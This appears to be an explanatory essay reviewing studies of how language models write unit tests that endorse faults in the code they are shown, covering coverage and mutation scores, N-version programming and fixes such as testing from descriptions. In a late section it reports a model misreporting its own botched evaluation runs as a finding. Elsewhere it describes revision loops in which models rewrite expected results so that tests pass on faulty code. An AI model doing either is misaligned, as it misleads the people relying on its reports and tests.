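Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 members of dedicated testing teams and identified twenty influences on whether testers try to confirm that software works or try to make it fail. Experience and time were the most important categories. The interviews suggested that experience encourages people to test beyond the specification, while time pressure keeps them within it.

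The time-pressure experiments support the second part of that account. The code-review experiment supports it more weakly. People who spent longer on the second change were more likely to find the corner case, but the experimenters didn't assign review times, and careful reviewers may both take more time and find more. The evidence on experience is more mixed. Experience helped in the 1994 experiments, where senior and graduate students represented advanced testers, but years of work made no difference on the reasoning puzzles.

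Incomplete specifications may also contribute to the preference for positive tests. Leventhal and colleagues found that more complete specifications partly reduced this preference, although only one of the other two experiments from 1994 supported this. One possible reason is that a fuller specification may also list inputs that the program should reject. A tester who follows that list will try more invalid inputs, which the 1994 experiments counted as negative tests, while still testing only what the specification covers. Sorting tests by whether the specification covers them would therefore show no change. Faults in cases that nobody thought to specify would remain as hard to find as before.

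The effort of working out expected results may also keep busy testers close to the specification. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly, because none of these experiments varied how hard the results were to work out. The bowling students seem to have worked them out well enough, since only 7 of their 224 tests expected a wrong answer, but bowling's scoring rules leave less room for doubt than the rules of most business software.

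Myers blamed the goal of showing that a program works. The developers in the code-review experiment were instead asked to find defects, and they still missed about half of them. So asking people to find defects isn't enough, but the developers might have missed even more if they had been asked to confirm that the code was correct. The experiment had no group with those instructions for comparison.

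Čaušević and colleagues suspected that programmers could take on a goal from the way they work, even if no one states it. In test-driven development, a programmer writes each test before the code that has to pass it, so the tests mainly describe what to build. Students who worked this way wrote fewer negative tests (29% of their tests) than students who wrote tests after the code (36%). Each group had only seven people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

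Giving people a method may help more than giving them a goal. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, a conference paper from October 2025, notes a lack of strategies for reducing confirmation bias and offers preliminary evidence that ChatGPT 4.0 also shows it when designing tests. In *TDDHQ*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark (2013) tried one possible remedy by combining test-driven development with equivalence partitioning, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tests at least one from each. The developers' tests improved noticeably in an initial evaluation. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right groups, since a tester who divides lists by length may never try a list with a tie.

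Whether people write their tests before or after the code seems to matter little. *On the Effectiveness of Unit Tests in Test-driven Development* cites three academic studies that found little or no difference in how well the two kinds of test caught defects. In the bowling experiment, the tests written first produced 284 failures and those written afterwards 290. A programmer who writes the tests first can't copy a wrong answer from the code, but a misunderstanding of the task can still end up in both the tests and the code because the same person writes them.

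## Does seeing faulty code lead a model to write tests that approve the fault?

Developers often give a language model finished code and ask it for tests. A model given `sorted(values)[-2]` can trace the code on `[5, 5, 3]` and write a test that expects 5. To expect 3 instead, it has to work out that the function is meant to return the second-largest distinct value.

### The first measurements

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests for short programming tasks. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old. Each model received every task in five forms: the description alone, correct code alone, faulty code alone, the description with correct code, and the description with faulty code. The faulty code came from wrong answers that the tested models had produced. When the models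 saw the description with correct code, 73.9% of their tests passed on a correct program, compared with 47.1% when they saw the description with faulty code and about 72% when they saw the description alone.

Huang and colleagues also used 41 faults from real Python projects. Tests that models wrote from the corrected code found 13.5% of them, and tests written from the faulty code found 7.1%. The researchers started with nearly 1,000 faults and kept only those for which the models wrote some correct tests, so both figures would probably be lower for real projects in general.

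Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, had models judge expected results supplied by somebody else. The models saw a Java method and a test, and had to say whether the test's assertion, the line that compares the actual result with the expected one, was correct. In some cases the researchers had put a small fault into the method. An assertion is correct if it matches what the method should do, so the fault doesn't change the right answer. But GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the method was correct and only 47% when it was faulty. In a later revision of the study, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% and 65%.

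Faulty code can lead a model to reject the right answer, but this experiment doesn't show that the model would then approve the code's wrong answer. The wrong assertions didn't have to match the fault, and all four models in the main experiment also rejected them more often when the code was faulty. Part of the fall in acceptance of correct assertions may therefore come from a general tendency to reject assertions about odd-looking code.

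### Separating misguided tests from harmless ones

Huang and colleagues tried to measure approval of the fault by counting the tests that passed on the faulty program. When the models saw only code, 34.8% of the tests they wrote from faulty code passed on the faulty program, compared with 26.3% of those they wrote from correct code. Zhao and colleagues found that this measure also counts harmless tests, such as the one that expects 8 from `[7, 8, 9]`. In their own data, an average of 93.8% of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the corrected code.

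Some of the earlier evidence survives this criticism. Tests that pass on both programs add equally to the pass rate on each, so subtracting one rate from the other removes them:

fault-revealing share − misguided share = pass rate on correct program − pass rate on faulty program

In Huang and colleagues' figures, the surplus of fault-revealing tests over misguided ones was 36 percentage points (62.3% − 26.3%) when models saw correct code and about 12 (47.0% − 34.8%) when they saw faulty code. Seeing faulty code therefore cut the surplus by about two-thirds. But these figures can't show whether the models wrote more misguided tests, fewer fault-revealing ones, or both.

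Zhao and colleagues ran every test on both the faulty and the corrected code, so they could tell whether a test approved the fault. They took 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects and the developers' corrections. Eleven models wrote the tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, none of them newer than 2025. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 13 sets of results. Each prompt told the model that it was a professional Java developer, gave it a method and parts of the surrounding class, and asked for unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The prompts contained the faulty method in one round and the corrected method in another.

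The tests from faulty code divided as follows:

| On the faulty version | On the corrected version | What the test does | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Doesn't distinguish the versions | About 58% |
| Passes | Fails | Asserts the fault (misguided) | 3.84% |
| Fails | Passes | Exposes the fault (fault-revealing) | 2.98% |
| Fails | Fails | Expects something that neither version does | About 16% |

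The remaining fifth or so presumably didn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't turn them into a runnable program. When the models saw the corrected code instead, 0.46% of their tests were misguided and 8.51% were fault-revealing. So seeing faulty code made misguided tests about eight times as common and fault-revealing tests about a third as common.

The figures for corrected code are an upper bound, since a tester who already had the corrected version wouldn't need to look for the fault. A model that copies its expected results from the corrected method also gets them right without knowing what the method is for, and its test then reveals the fault. If it copies them from the faulty method in the same way, it writes a misguided test.

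The 3.84% rate understates the risk because most tests use inputs on which the fault makes no difference, so they could not be misguided. The counts by method are a better measure. With faulty code in the prompt, the models wrote at least one misguided test for an average of 62 of the 318 methods, and at least one fault-revealing test for only 45.

Models that reason step by step did worse on faulty code than models that answer directly. On average, 4.61% of the reasoning models' tests were misguided, compared with 2.94% for the other models, and 2.54% were fault-revealing, compared with 3.51%. The two groups contain mostly different models, but the two models that can run with or without reasoning also did worse with it turned on. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, misguided tests rose from 3.22% to 3.92% and fault-revealing tests fell from 3.96% to 2.50%.

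Across the 13 sets of results, the number of misguided tests written from faulty code correlated at 0.90 with the number of fault-revealing tests written from corrected code. Some of that is because models that write more tests tend to produce more of both kinds, and the correlation between the percentages is lower, at 0.72. The rest may be because both kinds of test need the same skill. The model has to choose an input on which the faulty and corrected versions differ, and correctly work out what the code it is given will do with that input. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with a better grasp of code may be easier to mislead. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between a model's ability to write code and how far faulty code misled it, but they used older models, simpler tasks and a different measure.

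### How faulty code changes the probability of a test

A language model writes a test one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Zhao and colleagues used these probabilities to check whether faulty code makes a misguided test more likely. Suppose that a test *T* consists of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *tₙ*, and that the prompt contains code *C*. The sequence score is the average logarithm of the tokens' probabilities:

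*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *C*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the code and the part of the test before it. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more likely test. Dividing by *n* stops long tests from scoring worse just because they are long.

Companies don't release these probabilities for their closed models, so Zhao and colleagues used three open ones to score tests that other developers' models had written:

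| Scoring model | Misguided tests: faulty code | Misguided tests: corrected code | Fault-revealing tests: faulty code | Fault-revealing tests: corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

All three models gave misguided tests a higher probability after faulty code than after corrected code. The reverse held for fault-revealing tests. The differences per token are small but compound over a whole test. If the logarithms are natural, a change in average log probability from −1.31 to −1.21 raises a typical token's probability from 27% to 30%, which makes a 100-token test about 22,000 times as likely.

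The comparison isolates the effect of the code because the wording of the tests stays the same and only the code changes. But the scores would move in the same direction if the model had merely learned that tests tend to match the code before them, so the comparison doesn't show that the model has concluded the faulty behaviour is intended.

### Replacing the code with a description

If seeing the code causes the problem, one remedy is to hide it while the model writes tests. Zhao and colleagues first had the model read the method and write a docstring, a short description of what the method is meant to do. The model then wrote tests from that description without seeing the method's body, though it still saw the method's name, its inputs and parts of the surrounding class. For `StringUtils.equals`, the text-comparison method, this led to a test that exposes the fault by asserting that "abc"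 equals "abc" even when the program stores the two differently.

To see which part of the remedy mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared four prompts:

| What the model sees | Misguided tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with a fault-revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 48 | 73 |
| Faulty code only | 3.84% | 2.98% | 62 | 45 |
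| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 29 | 55 |
| Description and faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% | 61 | 52 |

The description alone raised the number of methods with a fault-revealing test from 45 to 73. Even with neither the code nor a description, the models exposed the fault in more methods than when they could read the code. A method's name and surroundings can reveal a lot about its purpose. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, replacing the meaningful names in developers' tests with ones like "test0" and "var0" cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging assertions from 62.5% to 47.1%. But names still leave the model a lot to guess, and with neither code nor description, only 57% of the tests passed on at least one version of the method, compared with 81% for the description alone.

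Adding the description to the code barely helped. Zhao and colleagues didn't test why. One possible reason is that the code gives an exact expected result for every input, while the description may not mention the case being tested. The description also came from the same faulty code, so it may contain the same mistake.

A description by the person who set the task may help tests catch more faults. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding the task description to faulty code raised the share of faulty programs that the tests caught from about 23% to about 38%. However, the share of tests that were correct stayed at 47%, and tests written from the description alone caught slightly more of the faulty programs, about 41%.

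Hiding the code also has a drawback, because a test needs technical details from the code to run. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, gave GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, an older model for code, tests for 36 recent Java faults. Each test already had an input that triggered the fault, and the model only had to supply the assertion. Given the test alone, the models distinguished the faulty version from the corrected one in about 41% of attempts. Showing them the whole faulty class raised that to 54%, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues.

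Most of the improvement came from an increase in the share of attempted assertions that compiled, from 49% to 76%. Of the assertions that compiled, about 83% were right when the model saw only the test, and about 70% when it saw the faulty class. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since easier cases may be more likely to compile without much context. Still, seeing the faulty class seems to have helped the models write code that compiles, while making their expected results somewhat less accurate. Zhao and colleagues' approach keeps much of the help with compiling because it removes only the body of the method under test.

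### Recovering the intended behaviour

Liang, Gan and colleagues point out in their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) that a description a model writes from faulty code is still based on that code. A model might describe the second-largest function as returning "the second-to-last item of the sorted list", which repeats the fault in English. It might instead write "the second largest value", which doesn't specify how to count repeated values. Only "the second largest distinct value" gives the right answer for `[5, 5, 3]`, and nothing in the code or the function's name indicates that repeats don't count.

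Zhao and colleagues therefore tried a stronger prompt. They told the model to look for mistakes in the method's logic and for missing safeguards, such as checks for empty inputs, and then to describe a correct version. Misguided tests fell to 1.91% and fault-revealing tests rose to 4.98%. The models exposed the fault in 87 methods on average, up from 73 with the simpler description and 45 with the code.

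One of the methods puts text into a web page as a tooltip. The faulty version doesn't convert ("escape") characters with a special meaning in web pages, so the text can break the page or let an attacker insert code. With the simpler prompt, the model wrote that the text "should be properly escaped", which left the conversion to whoever calls the method. That description led to three misguided tests and no fault-revealing ones. With the stronger prompt, the model described the method as doing the conversion itself, which led to five fault-revealing tests and no misguided ones.

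To see how much depends on the description, two people read all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus had written with the stronger prompt. Adding the two models together gives these results:

| The description | Number | Led to a fault-revealing test | Led to a misguided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the corrected behaviour | 349 | 135 (39%) | 24 (7%) |
| Neither corrects nor repeats the fault | 173 | 31 (18%) | 12 (7%) |
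| Repeats the fault | 114 | 20 (18%) | 47 (41%) |

Leaving the fault out of the description made misguided tests rare but did little to help tests expose the fault. To expose it, testers needed a description that stated the right behaviour, and even then the tests missed the fault in 61% of cases. For example, a tester can know that repeats don't count and still try only lists without repeats.

Tests can also miss faults that their inputs trigger. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined faults in code that models had written. The test suites detected at most about 30% of them, even with explicit descriptions of the right behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

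A model that looks for mistakes may also write tests that fail on correct code. With the stronger prompt, about 18% of the tests failed on both versions of the method, compared with 16% when the models worked from the code. Testers don't know in advance whether the code is faulty, so they have to spend time on each false alarm. Zhao and colleagues also tried the description method on the corrected code, where any failure was a false alarm. The tests ran slightly more of the code than before, and the share that failed rose only from 37.5%, which was already high, to 39.0%.

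The results may be better than a company would get on its own software. Defects4J contains well-known open-source projects, and Zhao and colleagues warn that models may misjudge what specialised or private code is for. The models may also have seen the Defects4J projects in training. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models weren't just recalling the developers' tests, because replacing the code with a description improved the results. But memory could also explain some of that improvement, since a model that remembered the corrected library could have written a better description.

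### When a test has to pass before anyone keeps it

Many tools run a model's tests and send any failures back for revision. This helps when a test fails because of a misspelt name. But when it fails because the code is wrong, the easiest revision is to change the expected result to whatever the code returned. Liang and colleagues warn that this can hide the violation the test had found.

Zhao and colleagues gave the models three rounds to revise their tests, using error messages from tests that hadn't run properly. When the models worked from faulty code, the revisions added an average of 32 misguided tests and 18 fault-revealing ones. When they worked from descriptions, the revisions added 18 misguided tests and 36 fault-revealing ones. Which kind increased more therefore depended largely on whether the models took the expected results from the code or from the descriptions.

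Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied a stricter process. They put small faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests had missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version and could revise it for up to six turns until it passed. Depending on the project, between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests were misguided, and between 2.4% and 4.8% were fault-revealing. An ordinary tool would have discarded the fault-revealing tests because they failed on the code it was testing.

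These rates are higher than Zhao and colleagues' 3.84%, but that doesn't mean Claude Haiku 4.5 is easier to mislead than the older models, because the process pushed every test towards passing on faulty code and the faults were artificial.

Misguided tests also tend to last. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its misguided test forward through the project's later changes. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still asserted the faulty behavior at the end, usually because nobody had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

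### Why the code has so much influence

A language model produces text that fits what came before it, so faulty code in the prompt should make tests that match the fault more likely. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the code, the tests and their probabilities changed too, and when they removed the code, misguided tests became rarer. The code in the prompt is therefore a cause of misguided tests. This does not explain why models take their expected results from the code when a name or description implies a different result.

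One reason may be the training data. Published tests usually pass on the code published with them, so a model that learns to predict tests from code will learn to make the two agree. Liang and colleagues describe CAT-LM, a model whose developers deliberately trained it on code files paired with their test files. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments varied the training data. To test it, researchers could train one model on ordinary pairs and another on pairs whose tests expose faults in the code, then compare the tests each writes for new faulty code.

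Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) took small programs from a public collection and changed one line in each to alter what it did. They then asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests that would pass. One program counted the different strings in a list, and the altered version ignored the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected 10, although the program in the prompt would print 9.

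Of the 119,163 tests for altered programs, 23,977 failed, and more than 99% of those passed on the original program. If the altered lines had been accidental faults, about a fifth of the tests would have revealed them. Haroon and colleagues think the models were following patterns from their training. The models may also have inferred each program's purpose from the rest of its code, or overlooked the change. Whatever the reason, models don't always follow the code they are given, and they may be less likely to when the program is familiar and the change is small.

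The request may also matter, because someone who asks for "unit tests for this code" may want regression tests, in which case expecting 5 from `[5, 5, 3]` is reasonable. But changing the request has helped less than this would predict. Konstantinou and colleagues warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, and it still based its judgements mainly on the code. Zhao and colleagues showed models the faulty code and told them to look for faults, then write tests as if somebody had fixed them. Of the resulting tests, 3.85% were misguided, almost the same share as without the instruction.

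The same search for faults worked much better when the models used it to write a description and then wrote the tests without seeing the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed the fault in 100 methods that way, and in 50 when it wrote the tests directly. It could evidently work out the intended behaviour in many cases where its direct tests missed the fault. However, the extra step of writing a description may also have made its analysis more careful. Zhao and colleagues put only the simpler descriptions beside the faulty code, so they didn't test whether a better description, with a clear instruction to trust it over the code, would be enough while the code was still visible.

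## Can a model find the faults in code it has just written?

Human programmers wrote the faulty methods in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Many developers now ask a model to write a program and then test it in the same conversation, so the tests have to catch the model's own mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone.

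### Tests before and after the code

The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. None of the five was among the strongest models of mid-2026. The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems that include descriptions, correct programs and tests. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, MBPP has 974 fairly basic ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones that together use 139 software libraries. Each model wrote ten programs for every task, on a setting that makes its answers vary.

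Konstantinou and colleagues kept only programs that ran without crashing, gave a wrong output on at least one of the collection's tests, and failed no more than half of them. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The detection rates therefore apply to faults that are fairly hard to find.

The models then wrote tests under several conditions. In three of them, the model started a new conversation and saw the task description, the faulty code or both. In another, the conversation contained the request for a program, a faulty program as the model's reply, and then a request for tests. The researchers inserted that reply from programs they had already collected, so that every condition dealt with the same faults. The models could revise a test only if it didn't compile, so unlike in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment, nothing pushed the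 tests towards passing.

Three more conditions used common techniques for getting a more careful answer. The model summarised the code before testing it, reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour, or wrote its tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. None of these removed the loss. The table shows how far each model's detection rate fell below its rate from the task description alone, in percentage points:

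| Model | Description and code, new conversation | Summarising the code first | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-verification questions | Same conversation as the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
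| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

The paper writes these differences with a percent sign, but they must be percentage points. A fall from 25% to 14% is 11 points, or 44% in relative terms. The bottom row averages the figures above it. The paper's own average is a point lower in two columns (13.4 for step-by-step reasoning and 11.7 for the same conversation). All the differences for individual models are statistically significant.

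Tests written from the code alone did worst of the three basic conditions, 15.1 points below those written from the description alone. Adding the description to the code gained only 1.9 points, and the gain wasn't statistically significant for any model. Zhao and colleagues had found much the same with real Java faults. Their models did better when a description replaced the code. In this study the summaries were added to the code, which may be why they didn't help.

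Claude Haiku 4.5 detected fewer faults with the self-verification questions, even though it wrote more tests (7,789 instead of 4,374).

### Triggering a fault without detecting it

To separate poor inputs from wrong expected results, Konstantinou and colleagues counted a fault as triggered if a test made the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs, whatever the test expected. They counted it as detected only if the test was also fault-revealing. For the second-largest function, this works out as follows:

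| Test | Triggers the fault? | Detects the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| `[7, 8, 9]`, expecting 8 | No | No |
| `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 3 | Yes | Yes |
| `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 5 | Yes | No, it passes on the faulty function |
| `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting an error | Yes | No, it fails on both functions |

Tests written from the task description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. Models that saw the code were apparently at least as good at finding inputs that trigger faults, perhaps because they could see from code such as `sorted(values)[-2]` which lists might cause trouble. But they more often got the expected result wrong. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the program's lines that the tests ran explained the difference.

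This suggests that wrong expected results were the main source of the loss, but the study didn't directly measure whether the expected results were correct. The gap between triggering and detection includes misguided tests, such as the one that expects 5, and tests whose expected result matches neither program, such as the one that expects an error. In an exception to the pattern, tests from the same conversation detected more faults than tests from the code alone, but for four of the five models they also triggered more, so better inputs may have contributed.

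If seeing the code helps a model choose test inputs but makes its expected results worse, it might help to split the work between two models, though the study didn't try this. One model could read the code and propose inputs, and another that has seen only the description could work out the expected results.

The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms. A set of tests counts as detecting a fault if one test reveals it, even if several others fail on both programs.

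### What a new conversation can fix

Models lost about as much when they saw the description and the code in a new conversation (13.2 points) as when they continued the conversation where the code had appeared (12.7 points). So the loss doesn't seem to depend on the code appearing as the model's own earlier reply. A developer who pastes the code into a new conversation should expect the same problem, but starting a conversation with only the task does help.

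Even that left 75% of the faults undetected. In some cases, no test used an input that exposed the fault. In others, the model may have misunderstood the task in the same way twice. If it takes "second largest distinct value" to mean the second item from the top, it will write `sorted(values)[-2]` for the program. If it is then asked for tests in a new conversation, without seeing the function, its tests will expect 5 from `[5, 5, 3]` instead of 3.

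A slip is easier to catch than a misreading. Suppose the model understands the task but forgets to remove repeats in one attempt out of ten. If it works out the answer for `[5, 5, 3]` afresh, it will probably get 3, and the test will expose the fault. Working out the answer afresh protects well against slips but hardly at all against a misreading that the model repeats every time. Ten programs per task would help tell the two apart, since a fault that appears in one of the ten is probably a slip, and one that appears in all ten is probably a misreading.

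Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than tests written from description and code together, even when the description was altered. Konstantinou and colleagues tested three altered versions of each MBPP description, since vague descriptions should be misread more often and might make the code the better guide. The advantage was 14.0 points when the description left out information, 11.6 when it used vaguer words, and 10.6 when its syntax and formatting were changed. For some models, an altered description did better than the original.

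This result is encouraging, but the experiment changed only what the tester saw, and the faulty programs still came from the full descriptions. In practice, a program's writer and tester usually start from the same vague request, and both may make the same wrong assumption about what it leaves out. MBPP has also been public since 2021, so the models may have recognised some tasks from a few words.

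### Programs written separately can fail together

Engineers worried about shared misreadings long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, which works only if the programmers make different mistakes. Testers who work out expected results by hand face a similar limit. They are computing the program's output a second time for each input, and this exposes a fault only if they avoid the programmer's error.

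Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program they had checked at length.

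The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If two programs *A* and *B* fail independently, the probability that both fail on a given input is the product of their failure rates:

*P*(both fail) = *p*(*A*) × *p*(*B*)

One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both should have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. Instead, the second program failed on all 323 inputs that the first did. Across all 27 programs, if failures were independent, more than one program should have failed on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

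About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical methods. They didn't think the specification was at fault, since they had already corrected it after problems in an earlier experiment.

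In the one case Knight and Leveson describe, the student with the most experience of this type of software still wrote a program that had several faults in common with others. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults. If the second suggestion is right, independent testers help less with a program that has already passed many tests, because more of its remaining faults are ones another person would also make.

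Still, a second program would have exposed most of the failures. The programs in the experiment failed 18,962 times, and about 80% of those failures were on inputs that the other 26 programs all handled correctly. One poor program accounts for half of the failures, which makes that share higher than it would otherwise be. Even when two programs failed on the same input, they may have given different wrong answers, and comparing the answers would then have revealed an error.

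The experiment used one fairly small problem, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to others. It also doesn't show how often different language models make the same mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they could well share more misconceptions than the 27 students did. Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again now that models write them so cheaply. Having many versions is much less useful if they fail on the same inputs.

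### Would a different model notice?

Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test whether a second model would find more faults than the first, but they list independent models among the arrangements that might give different results. There is reason to doubt that a second model would do better if it also sees the code, because faulty Java methods misled Zhao and colleagues' eleven models even though none of the models had written them.

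Older evidence on verdicts is similar. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected "counterfeits", model-written programs that are faulty but pass a weak check, such as a tenth of the available tests. They mixed these with an equal number of correct programs and asked models which were which. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they mostly erred by accepting faulty programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and didn't lean towards accepting.

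The models had no more trouble with their own counterfeits than with those from other models. Counterfeits from weak models were about as hard to judge as those from strong ones. So in 2024 it made little difference whether a model reviewed its own code or another model of similar ability did, though a more capable reviewer helped a great deal. These models are now old, and a current one would probably reject most of these counterfeits.

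In one of the errors, GPT-3.5 judged a faulty bracket-checking program correct. The program had to check that every opening bracket in a text had a corresponding closing bracket, but the counterfeit only counted both kinds and compared the totals, so it would accept "><", in which the closing bracket comes first. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write the function itself, its version required the closing bracket to come after the opening one. The error was therefore not a shared misreading of the task, because the model applied the requirement when writing code but not when judging somebody else's.

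In another task, models saw a program and an input, without the problem statement, and had to predict the output. When the counterfeit's output was wrong, models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted what a correct program would have returned. This is the opposite of the usual mistake in test writing, where the model copies what the faulty code does. Predicting the correct output instead of the actual one would make a model a poor reviewer, but it might help the model write good tests. For example, a model that wrongly thinks the second-largest function returns 3 for `[5, 5, 3]` will approve the function when reviewing it, but it will also use 3 as the expected output in a test, and running that test will expose the fault.

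Gu and colleagues also told models that a counterfeit was wrong, without saying why, and asked them to repair it. In most settings, the models succeeded less often than they would have by writing a new program. This is another reason to start again from the task, though a failing test gives a model much more information than being told only that the code is wrong.

A reviewer may also favour its own work when choosing between two pieces. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could increase it.

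This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result that models judged their own counterfeits no differently from other counterfeits. A program either meets its specification or doesn't, whereas a choice between two answers often depends more on taste, and a model may find in its own answer the qualities it was aiming for. Using a different model as the judge should reduce that bias, but it won't catch a mistake that both models make.

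*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra missed a fault of its own when it had no rival work to compare. It had to evaluate other models in a pilot experiment, but it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who checked only whether the report matched the data would have found nothing wrong, because the runs really had failed.

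## Do high coverage and mutation scores show that a test suite can find faults?

Researchers who collect or plant faults can count how many a test suite finds. Developers don't know what faults an ordinary program contains, so they usually judge its tests by coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests run, and by mutation score, which measures how many artificial faults the tests catch.

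### What the scores measure

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests reach. If a program checks whether a list is empty, full branch coverage requires one test with an empty list and one with a non-empty list.

The second-largest function has one working line and no decisions, so a single test, `[7, 8, 9]` expecting 8, gives it full coverage by both measures. The function is faulty because it lacks a step that removes repeats, but coverage measures only code that exists, so it can't reveal the missing step. Coverage also ignores expected results, so a test that ran the function and checked nothing would get the same coverage.

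Mutation testing does use the tests' expected results. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different number or `<` in place of `<=`. A test catches, or "kills", a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that differ in behaviour from the original

Some changes have no effect on any input, and the score leaves those out because no test could catch them. Here are three mutants of the second-largest function and three tests:

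| Program | `[7, 8, 9]`, expecting 8 | `[9, 7, 8]`, expecting 8 | `[5, 3, 5]`, expecting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, `sorted(values)[-2]` | Returns 8, passes | Returns 8, passes | Returns 5, passes |
| `sorted(values)[-1]` | Returns 9, caught | Returns 9, caught | Returns 5, missed |
| `sorted(values)[-3]` | Returns 7, caught | Returns 7, caught | Returns 3, caught |
| `values[-2]` (no sorting) | Returns 8, missed | Returns 7, caught | Returns 3, caught |

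The middle test runs every line and catches all three mutants, but it can't reveal the fault because its numbers are all different. The last test expects 5, which is wrong, because somebody copied it from the faulty function's output. It still catches two mutants, because both return the right answer for this list, 3, and the test rejects it.

A test that expected 3 would fail on the original function. Mutation testing normally starts from a suite in which every test passes, so the tester would have to remove the one test that finds the fault.

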